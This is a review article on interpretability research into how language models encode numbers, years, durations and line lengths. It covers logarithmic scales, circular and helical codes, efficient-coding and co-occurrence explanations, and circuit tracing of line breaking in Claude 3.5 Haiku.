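The first entry places n on a logarithmic line. The other two place its last digit on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. As n grows, the point moves round the circle and along the line, so it traces a helix. Researchers have reported helices in models that do addition, though with a linear rather than a logarithmic axis.

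| n | Entry on the line | Entries on the circle | Distance from 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 8.36 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0 |
| 48 | 8.41 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| 57 | 8.78 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.42 |
| 470 | 13.36 | (1, 0) | 5.26 |

Each method would describe these vectors differently. Over the integers from 1 to 1,000, the first entry accounts for about 82 per cent of the variance, so PCA would find a logarithmic line. A circular probe would read the last digit perfectly from the other two entries. Similarity ratings based on distance would mostly follow size, but 47 would be rated more similar to 57 than to 48.

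The line and the circle also complement each other. Suppose noise can shift a point by up to 0.3. From the line alone, 47 could be any number from 41 to 53. Neighbouring digits on the circle are 0.62 apart, so the last digit can still be read as 7, and 47 is the only number in that range that ends in 7. For 470, the line gives a range from 410 to 539, which contains 13 numbers ending in 0. To identify 470, the model would need another circle for the tens digit.

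This explains how the published results can all be correct. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared numbers of very different sizes, where the coarse part dominates. The circular and sinusoidal probes had to identify exact integers, which requires the fine part. Zhu and colleagues' linear probes predicted logarithms and were usually off by more than 1 per cent, as expected if they read mainly the coarse part. The example shows only that the codes are compatible, since none of these studies separated both parts in one model and measured how much each contributes.

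### Numbers, durations and distances compared

Cacioli tried to resolve the dispute with methods from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. The study used 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 spatial distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Its main method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between every pair of activation vectors (325 pairs for 26 numbers) and correlates these distances with those that a theory predicts.

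Numbers, durations and distances were all spaced logarithmically in all 16 of the later layers of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For numbers in Llama, the correlation with logarithmic distances was 0.93 to 0.96 in the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for linear distances. Durations were sometimes slightly less compressed, and a power curve fitted them better than a logarithm in 9 of those 16 layers in Llama.

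These results strongly favour a compressed scale over a linear one, but they provide little evidence for or against periodic codes. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the other curves fitted badly, which never happened. The numbers tested would also have hidden a code for the last digit, because all those from 10 upwards except 15 end in 0.

Cacioli tested whether the models' behaviour followed Weber's law by asking them to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and did better when the ratio between the quantities was larger. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites for humans, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral was right in 74.8 per cent of cases, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities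 than on their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Of the two main models, only Llama showed the human pattern. In a later exploratory test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct also showed a ratio effect, with a Weber fraction of 0.18 and a wider confidence interval than Llama's.

Llama resembles humans less closely than the single figure suggests. Its accuracy rose only from 75 per cent at a ratio of 1.05 to 89 per cent at a ratio of 3. An observer with constant noise on a logarithmic scale who scored 75 per cent at a ratio of 1.2 would score about 57 per cent at 1.05 and almost 100 per cent at 3. Many of Llama's errors therefore probably had a cause other than such noise, such as misreading the expressions.

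Both models compared durations and distances at chance, with 47 to 50 per cent correct, even though their activations for these quantities were logarithmically spaced. The questions mixed units, so a model had to convert between them to compare, for example, one year with 200 days. Cacioli found that equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. The study plan called for a repeat in a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not run it. The models may therefore have failed at conversion rather than comparison, so it is unclear whether they can use the logarithmic spacing.

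The patching results have similar weaknesses. The planned test failed because both models already compared written numerals almost perfectly (97.6 and 99.4 per cent correct), which left little room for an effect. These scores suggest that Mistral's 50 per cent on another set of numerals came from the question's format rather than an inability to compare. Cacioli then repeated the patching with expressions such as "three dozen". The table compares pushes along the magnitude direction with pushes in random directions.

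| Model and layer | Average shift in the answer's probability (percentage points) | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest logarithmic order) | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest logarithmic order) | 0.1 | 2.29 |

In Mistral, as in Llama, the shift was smaller in the later layer, but the ratio fell only slightly. The contrast between layers is therefore convincing in one model at most. The magnitude direction also came from the overfitted probe. Many other directions would have fitted the 26 numbers equally well, and Cacioli tested none of them.

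The base version of Llama, which has not been trained to follow instructions, had logarithmic spacing as clear as the instruction-trained version's but answered the comparison questions at chance. The spacing therefore arises while the model learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to answer such questions.

### Years around a reference date

The same four digits can name a number or a year. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 and then repeated the test with the word "number" in place of "year". They compared logarithmic distance and edit distance with a distance centred on 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, this distance is

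|log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||

In base-10 logarithms, the distance between 2015 and 1925 is 1, because they lie 10 and 100 years from 2025 and the logarithms of 10 and 100 differ by 1. The distance between 1925 and 1525 is only about 0.7, although they are 400 years apart. For two years on opposite sides of 2025, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms.

For numbers, ordinary logarithmic distance fitted best in 9 of the 12 models. For years, distance from 2025 fitted best in 6, with an R² of only 0.04 in Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.31 and 0.63 in the other five. In GPT-4o, distance from 2025 also fitted best when the prompt called the items numbers, so the effect in that model was not specific to years. The researchers assumed the reference date of 2025. When they looked instead for the years that each model distinguished most sharply, five models showed a fairly clear point between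 2010 and 2024. The ratings support a reference date near the present in some larger models, but not in language models generally.

Li and colleagues also found units that responded more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". In several large models, the average activation of these units was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in average activation over past years. Average activation would then be a summation code for distance from the present. The fits were weaker in smaller models. The researchers did not switch the units off to see whether the ratings changed.

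The pattern may come from the training text. Separate models that only convert text into vectors also placed years far from the present close together, and distance from 2025 fitted their spacing best in two of three cases. Few texts describe particular events in 2400 or 2410, so training gives a model little basis for distinguishing those years.

### Time horizons from a day to five centuries

A time horizon is how far ahead an event or plan lies. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied ten horizons in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used sentences that differed only in the time phrase. For example, they replaced "tomorrow" in "The family is eagerly waiting for their child to be born tomorrow" with phrases up to "in five hundred years". They found a direction for time by training probes on other sentences to separate short horizons, such as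 "this afternoon", from long ones, such as "in a decade". They then averaged the activations for each horizon and measured where each average lay along this direction.

Position increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of days. Averaged over layers, R² ranged from 0.905 in Pythia-12B to 0.954 in Qwen3-14B. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the models represent the lengths of the horizons on a logarithmic scale, not just their order.

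Gupta and Shenk's comparison does not establish this. The horizons increase by roughly similar ratios, from a day to a week, a month, six months and so on, so their ranks from 1 to 10 account for 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of days. Rank and logarithm therefore make almost the same predictions. They compared the two explanations with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logarithm scored better by 2.6 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, but they treat any difference below 6 as inconclusive. It also scored better in 97 per cent of individual layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because neighbouring layers share most of their content. Horizons at uneven ratios, such as one day, two days and 100 years, would distinguish the explanations much better.

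In every model, a line with one bend fit better than the logarithm by 11 to 20 points, and an S-shaped curve did so by 8 to 13. Gupta and Shenk treat these more flexible curves as refinements of the logarithmic law that capture a flattening at horizons of several centuries. With only ten data points, a standard small-sample correction would reduce these margins by at least 6 points, so the bend is plausible but not certain in every model.

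The straight line also describes only one direction in activation space. A smooth curve through the ten average vectors, drawn using the ten main directions of variation, was typically three to six times as long as the straight distance between its ends, so the activations wind considerably as they advance along the time direction. Some of this winding may reflect wording, since each horizon had only one phrase. The study did not check whether "in a decade" and "in 3,650 days" produce similar activations.

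Gupta and Shenk then asked whether the attention heads that encode the horizon are the ones that affect the output. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could separate short from long horizons using each head's output, and again by how much the model's output changed when they patched each head with activations from a run with the other horizon. When the prompts named the time explicitly, the two top-ten lists shared no heads in six models and one head in the seventh. When the time was only implied, they shared at most three. Across all heads, the two rankings had a weak positive correlation, between 0.04 and 0.31 with explicit prompts.

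Probes could read the horizon from most heads with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so a head's exact rank may depend on small differences. Even so, the heads that encoded the horizon best were clearly a poor guide to which heads influenced the output. In every model except Gemma2-2B, at least 72 per cent of the blocks that transform each token's vector separately had a noticeable effect on the output, compared with 3 to 27 per cent of the attention heads. The models may therefore process time largely outside the heads.

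### Whether number, time and distance share one axis

Several magnitudes can each have logarithmic spacing without sharing one direction in activation space. In a space with thousands of dimensions, numbers could follow one logarithmic line and durations another at right angles to it. Both would pass Cacioli's tests, which examined each magnitude separately. Walsh's theory of a common magnitude system in the brain faces the same problem, since similar codes can exist in separate groups of neurons.

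The available evidence weighs against a single axis, at least in later layers. In Cacioli's models, even durations in seconds and durations in minutes did not align. Li and colleagues found that the same digits activated different units depending on whether they appeared with the word "year" or "number". In the Qwen models, the numerical distance between years also became harder to decode in the last layers. Years and numbers may still share a code in early layers, which reflect a year's numerical value.

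A direct test would train a probe on plain numbers and apply it to durations such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". A probe that read only the numeral would rank 5 minutes as longer, while one that had found a common scale of magnitude would rank 2 hours as longer. Patching could then test whether the models use that scale, for example by shifting activations along the number direction and checking whether a model judges a duration to be longer. Cacioli, Li and colleagues, and Gupta and Shenk did not run such tests, so their results do not show whether all three magnitudes share any part of the code.

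## Theories of why these codes arise

Two main theories derive these shapes from a network's training data. Efficient coding uses how often each magnitude occurs to predict how finely a system should distinguish it from its neighbours. Co-occurrence theory predicts lines, circles and waves from which words appear near each other.

### Efficient coding and the logarithmic scale

Suppose a unit's output has 100 distinguishable levels. It carries the most information when all levels occur equally often, because a level that is rarely used is mostly wasted. Common magnitudes should therefore spread over many levels, while rare ones share a few. A summation code achieves this if the response to a magnitude s equals the cumulative distribution F(s), the share of magnitudes no larger than s.

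If magnitudes between 1 and 1,000 occur with a frequency proportional to 1/s, their probability density is c/s, where c = 1/ln 1,000. Then

F(s) = ∫₁ˢ (c/t) dt = ln s / ln 1,000 = (log₁₀ s)/3

The best code is logarithmic. It gives a third of the levels to each of the magnitude ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, derived the equivalent result for a tuned code with a fixed number of neurons and a fixed total firing rate. In the best arrangement, the density of preferred magnitudes is proportional to the probability p(s), and the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to 1/p(s). If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to s, which is Weber's law. They compared the theory with data on five properties of sights and sounds, including the frequency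 of a tone and the speed of a moving image but not number. For the four with suitable data, the theory accounted for 40 to 69 per cent of the variation in neurons' tuning widths.

Real text only roughly follows the 1/s rule. In a public sample of web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of integers up to 1,000 was proportional to s^(−0.773). Integrating this gives

F(s) = (s^0.227 − 1) / (1,000^0.227 − 1)

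which is a power law and not a logarithm. The table compares it with the exponent of about 0.01 that Cacioli fitted to language models' activations.

| Scale | Share of the range for 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Power law predicted from the text (0.227) | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| Power law fitted to the models (0.01) | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 33% | 33% |

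The models therefore compress numbers more than efficient coding predicts from this count. The prediction is that each tenfold step is about 1.7 times as long as the one before, but AlQuabeh and colleagues measured factors between 0.54 and 1.33. A frequency exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, on which each tenfold step is 3.2 times as long as the last, although Cacioli argues that the theory gives approximately logarithmic spacing for any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5. The models' training data may follow a different exponent from this count. Cacioli also fitted straight-line distances, which level off where a manifold bends, so the spacing along the curve may be less compressed than the fit suggests.

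### Efficient codes without scarce resources

The derivation assumes that levels, neurons or spikes are scarce. Artificial networks have no comparable limit on energy and usually have units to spare. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers another reason why these networks might still favour common inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. The paper proves that, in a simplified network without nonlinear units, the weights for common or highly variable features grow fastest. If training stops before the other weights catch up, the network remains more sensitive to the common features.

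A network trained on ordinary photographs was most sensitive to changes in the most common hues, and shifting all hues in the training photographs by 90 degrees shifted this sensitivity accordingly. Rotating the photographs by 45 degrees made networks more sensitive to diagonal lines, but they kept some of their sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones, partly because of how they sample images. How common a hue or orientation is in the training data thus affects how sensitive a network is to it, though nobody has yet shown the same effect for the size of numbers in a language model.

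*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a result that seems to count against efficient coding. In the brain, the variability of magnitude estimates grows in proportion to the magnitude. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers in five sentences and measured how much its activations varied between sentences. If this variability grew in proportion to the number, the exponent relating the two would be 1. Along the main magnitude axis, the exponents were −0.19 and −0.21 in the instruction-trained Llama and Mistral models, so larger numbers varied less.

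However, Weber's law requires an exponent of 1 only on a linear scale. On the logarithmic scale that Cacioli had found in these models, the exponent should be 0. Across the whole activation space, the exponents were between −0.03 and −0.05, and they were even closer to 0 after Cacioli subtracted each sentence's average effect. The variation comes from differences in context rather than random noise, so it is only a rough substitute for variability in the brain.

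Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derived the same cumulative rule for a summation code and looked for number units in 17 language models. When they ranked units by linear correlation with number, which gives tuned units low scores, they found only summation units. When they used a criterion that allowed for a peak, they found hundreds to thousands of tuned units in every model. The models therefore follow the predicted summation code only in part. A tuned code can also be efficient, so the tuned units are not evidence against efficient coding in general. Comparing the density of their preferred numbers with how often those numbers occur would be more informative.

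### Co-occurrence and the circle of months

Efficient coding can explain a compressed line but not why months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns static word vectors, also called word embeddings. For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur together within a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The theory uses a matrix whose entries are approximately

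Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often.

Training makes the product of two words' vectors approximate their entry in M. If the vectors have only d entries, the best approximation uses the d leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list with one value per word that M merely multiplies by a constant λ, its eigenvalue:

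Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ φ(j) = λ φ(i)

Each word's vector contains its value from each leading eigenvector, multiplied by √λ.

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Call it C(m) for an interval of m months. To check that a cosine is an eigenvector, set φ(j) = cos(30°j), which completes one cycle in 12 months. For month i, the sum over all intervals is

Σ C(m) cos(30°(i + m)) = cos(30°i) Σ C(m) cos(30°m) − sin(30°i) Σ C(m) sin(30°m)

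The last sum is zero, because C is the same for m months ahead and m months back while the sine changes sign. This leaves the original cosine multiplied by λ₁ = Σ C(m) cos(30°m). The matching sine has the same eigenvalue, and together the two waves place the months on a circle. The same argument works for waves with two, three or more cycles a year.

For example, suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, down to 1/64 at six months. The eigenvalue is 1.98 for one cycle a year, 0.98 for two, 0.61 for three and 0.33 for six. Another eigenvector has the same value for every month, so it doesn't separate them. The table gives some of the resulting coordinates, with January at angle zero.

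| Month | One cycle a year | Two cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| January | (0.58, 0) | (0.41, 0) |
| February | (0.50, 0.29) | (0.20, 0.35) |
| April | (0, 0.58) | (−0.41, 0) |
| July | (−0.58, 0) | (0.41, 0) |

The first pair of coordinates accounts for 44 per cent of the variance between months, so a plot of the two main directions shows the months in a circle in calendar order. The second pair, which accounts for 22 per cent, puts January and July at the same point and makes the circle bend up and down in a three-dimensional plot.

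Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The main exception was "May", which was out of place in the embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma could use context to distinguish the two meanings, and its representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

### Years, ripples and linear probes

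Years do not repeat, and Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they complete a fractional number of cycles between the first year and the last, so the main directions show an open curve instead of a circle. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and appear as ripples along the curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve also has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about particular years breaks the symmetry.

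A linear probe can recover the year by adding these waves in suitable proportions, because enough waves approximate a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1, the standard formula with whole numbers of cycles is

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first sine alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first five give 0.89 and the first ten give 0.94, so a probe can score highly even though no single direction in the activations is a timeline. This fits Barenholtz's finding that static word vectors already contain much of the date information that probes read from Llama-2.

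The same reasoning applies to places if how often two places occur together depends on the distance between them. For the 48 contiguous US states, positions along the main directions in embeddings and in Gemma varied slowly across the map, much as the theory predicts. The match is only qualitative because the states are unevenly spaced. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky.

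### Why the circle survives deletion

The circle of months can form without information about how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry in M to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, trained on a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near both "December" and "January", so these months get similar vectors even without any direct link. If N words vary with the season, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, whereas the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors barely change. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months restored the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The result depends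 on the embeddings having far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the deleted entries exactly, and the circle would disappear.

The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers, whose activations change with context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests why the theory carries over. The average effect of attention on a word correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics, so transformers may keep rebuilding the shapes those statistics favour.

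### Distance along a manifold

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines what distances on such curves mean. It compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The paper assumes that for nearby values of a magnitude, the cosine similarity between their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For small d, the similarity is then about 1 − ad², where a is a positive constant.

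Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so changing the magnitude by a small amount d moves the vector by about √(2a) × d. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the manifold is proportional to distance in the magnitude, even if the manifold bends so much that the straight-line distance between its ends is misleading.

To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along these links. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the points were almost perfectly in order, but the distances were not proportional to differences in years. They then tried the logarithm of 2019 − year, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900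 to 1910. They chose this formula after the linear one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The original circular distance fitted well for dates within a year in an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors, with a correlation of 0.97.

The stretched years are a problem for exact co-occurrence symmetry. If the inner product of two years' vectors is C(d), where d is the number of years between them, the squared distance between the vectors is 2C(0) − 2C(d), so every decade should be equally long. Efficient coding could account for the stretching if mentions of a year become rarer in proportion to its age, but Modell and colleagues did not count how often each year is mentioned.

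A manifold might bend because this gives the next layer access to more functions of the value it encodes. If a value z is encoded along a simple arc, a linear readout can recover z but little else. If the curve bends through more dimensions, the readout can also recover z², z³ and other functions of z.

### Periodic spikes and readable remainders

Integers do not repeat as months do, so their periodic codes need a separate explanation. *Convergent Evolution* measured how strongly the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 varied at each period. Spikes appeared at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system tested, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. Even a count of how often each number occurs in text has these spikes. One likely reason is that people round numbers. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes peaks in number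 frequencies at multiples of ten and models them as approximations.

A spike at period 10 shows only that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on differ, so a linear probe may still be unable to read the last digit. Suppose an embedding has one entry, equal to the last digit plus B times the number formed by the remaining digits. With B = 0.01, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 become 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, and all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 8. With B = 10, the entry is the number itself, so numbers ending in 7 are scattered among the others. The averages for successive last digits differ by 1 in both cases, so the spike is equally strong, but a linear probe can read the digit only when B = 0.01.

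The researchers trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text to find out what makes remainders readable. The scores below show how well the last digit can be read, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
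| Sequences of only two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes remained after every alteration to the text, so frequency alone can produce them. Whether the last digit is readable, however, depends on the surrounding words, other numbers and longer context. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 were almost unreadable even with unaltered text.

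The type of network matters too. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer but scored about 0. Adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, as in transformers, largely fixed the low score. Two newer recurrent designs scored between 70 and 80. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

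Training on addition can also lead to these codes, but only if numbers span several tokens. With three digits per token, adding 700 and 600 in one position gives the token 300 and a carry of 1. The model must learn sums that wrap round at 1,000, and remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 help it do so. When every sum fits into one token, nothing wraps round, and the code depends on the optimiser and the random starting weights. The number base also affects the code's periods. Remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 could be read from models trained in base 15, but no remainders could be read from those trained in base 16. One proposed explanation is that 10 and 15 are products of different primes, while 16 is not.

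### Testing the theories against each other

Efficient coding and co-occurrence theory differ on whether a number's frequency matters. In efficient coding, frequency determines how much space a number receives. Co-occurrence theory divides co-occurrence counts by each word's frequency, so only which words a number appears with should matter. It could still produce a logarithmic line if the co-occurrence of two numbers depended on their ratio, because the waves would then be evenly spaced in log n. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and states, but did not test whether the co-occurrence of numbers depends on their ratio.

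The model trained on randomly replaced numbers would be a useful test case, because its text preserved how often each number appears but not which words it appears with. The order of numbers should remain in the model's embeddings if frequency alone produces it, and vanish if co-occurrence does. However, *Convergent Evolution* reports only on the model's periodic structure, not on how its embeddings space numbers by size.

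Few other studies change the training data for magnitudes. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), networks learned to send each other messages about the number of items in a set. Varying how often each number appeared in training had no clear effect on the complexity of the messages, contrary to a simple form of efficient coding. But this result for messages between small networks may not apply to activations inside a language model.

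Even a correct theory of why a shape arises would not show whether the model uses the shape. Seasonal words would produce a circle of months even in a system that never had to calculate with dates. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), earlier work found that models can represent cyclic concepts on a circle without computing with it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances between weekdays or months in a model's activations approximately match distances between the corresponding outputs. This match would be expected if the model used the circle, but both sets of distances could also reflect the same statistics in the training text. In *Convergent Evolution*, the model trained on unaltered text later learned addition much faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Readable remainders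 may have helped, but replacing the numbers also removed everything else that text can teach about them.

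## Circuit tracing and interventions: counting, comparing and adding

Researchers can find out whether a model uses an orderly shape by tracing the computation around it. They look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that performs a particular task, and work out what each component contributes. They then change activations in the circuit to check the explanation. They have traced circuits for counting the characters in a line, comparing two years and adding two numbers.

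### One line of text

Many documents break each line before it exceeds a fixed number of characters. To continue such a document, a language model has to predict the line breaks, although its input consists of tokens without their lengths in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this.

The main example limits each line to 50 characters. Its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including the space before it, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits.

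The model also has to infer the limit. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have extended it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The model therefore needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

### How token lengths become a count

The embeddings of tokens already reflect how many characters each contains. Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough count, using approximately this rule:

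count ≈ 4 × tokens since the last line break + correction for long or short tokens

A token averages roughly four characters. If the line about aluminium has nine tokens, the first term is 36, and corrections for longer tokens such as "element" must add the other 6.

It takes several heads to count along a whole line. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head, for example, attends to the break for about four tokens, during which its output indicates a count near 16, and its output indicates a higher count once its attention has moved away. Other heads switch at different points, so the heads' combined output changes along the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the blocks that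 transform each token's vector separately out of their analysis, because attention affected the count about four times as much.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six directions to capture 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe after the second layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. As with years, a linear probe can succeed on a curve by combining several directions. The R² makes the count look more exact than it is, since probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters.

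### Features that tile the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found this curve in pieces. They used a separately trained network that describes Haiku's activations with a dictionary of ten million features. Only a few of these features are active for any token. An attribution graph shows which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt.

Ten of these features depended on the position in the line. Each was most active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widened as the count increased. The tuning curves of number neurons also widen this way when plotted on a linear scale. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Usually two or three features are active at once, and their relative strengths locate a point between them, so ten features can describe 150 counts quite accurately.

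Each feature is tuned to a range of counts, but this is weak evidence that Haiku itself has separate components tuned to different counts. A dictionary that can use only a few features at a time would probably divide any smooth curve into overlapping ranges. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, so the division is at least not specific to one dictionary.

### How attention compares two curves

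The model next has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose key has the largest inner product with the query. At each line break, the model represents the previous line's width as a point on a curve similar to the one for the count.

In the residual stream, the two curves are only weakly aligned. The highest cosine similarity between a count and a width is about 0.25, and it occurs when they are equal. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, transform the curves so that the highest similarity is close to 1 and occurs when the count is slightly below the width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

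A simplified example shows how a rotation can do this. Suppose that the model places a count i and a width w on circles, with 2 degrees for each character, and that the head rotates the count forward by 8 characters. Then

query · key = cos(2° × (w − i − 8))

For a width of 50, this product reaches its maximum of 1 at a count of 42. The peak is broad, since the product is still 0.96 at a count of 50. With 12 degrees per character, the product at 50 would drop to −0.10, but the peak would recur every 30 characters, so a count of 12 would also give 1. A curve that combines slow and fast rotations can have one sharp peak. If the model stored each magnitude as a single number, the head could only scale, shift and multiply them, so the result would keep rising or falling with the count and have no peak near the limit.

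A single boundary head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads, each with a different offset. In one set of three, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 remaining characters, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve on which the counts from 0 to 20 are about evenly spaced.

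### A straight boundary for the decision

Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word along directions at right angles to each other. A straight boundary can then separate the cases:

break the line if space left − length of next word < 0

For "tin" the difference is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. For "aluminum" it is 8 − 9 = −1, so the line breaks. If increases in word length and in characters left both moved the activations the same way along one direction, the activations would reflect only the sum of the two. A nine-character word with 8 characters left and an eight-character word with 9 left would both give 17, although only the second fits.

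Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It separated places that had a line break from places that did not, with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word. The explanation is incomplete for words of several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

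### Interventions and illusions

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers changed it at the end of the aluminium example. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six main directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those directions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Similar experiments on the two main directions for the space left also changed the model's decisions.

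These interventions show that both magnitudes affect line breaking. The evidence for the rotation comes instead from multiplying the count and width vectors by a head's weights. The boundary head's weights aligned the vectors, while those of a random head in the same layer produced almost no structure.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. In files that list changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where counting might restart, and some of the heads that count characters attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break where it should have. The researchers call this a visual illusion, and it also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

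They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but left it the most likely token. A few, mainly symbols used in code, lowered it much more. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. This is good evidence for the role of these heads, because their behaviour on other text suggested the error before anyone had observed it.

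### Attempts to reproduce the result

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the count. The table gives the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² | Best layer |
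|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
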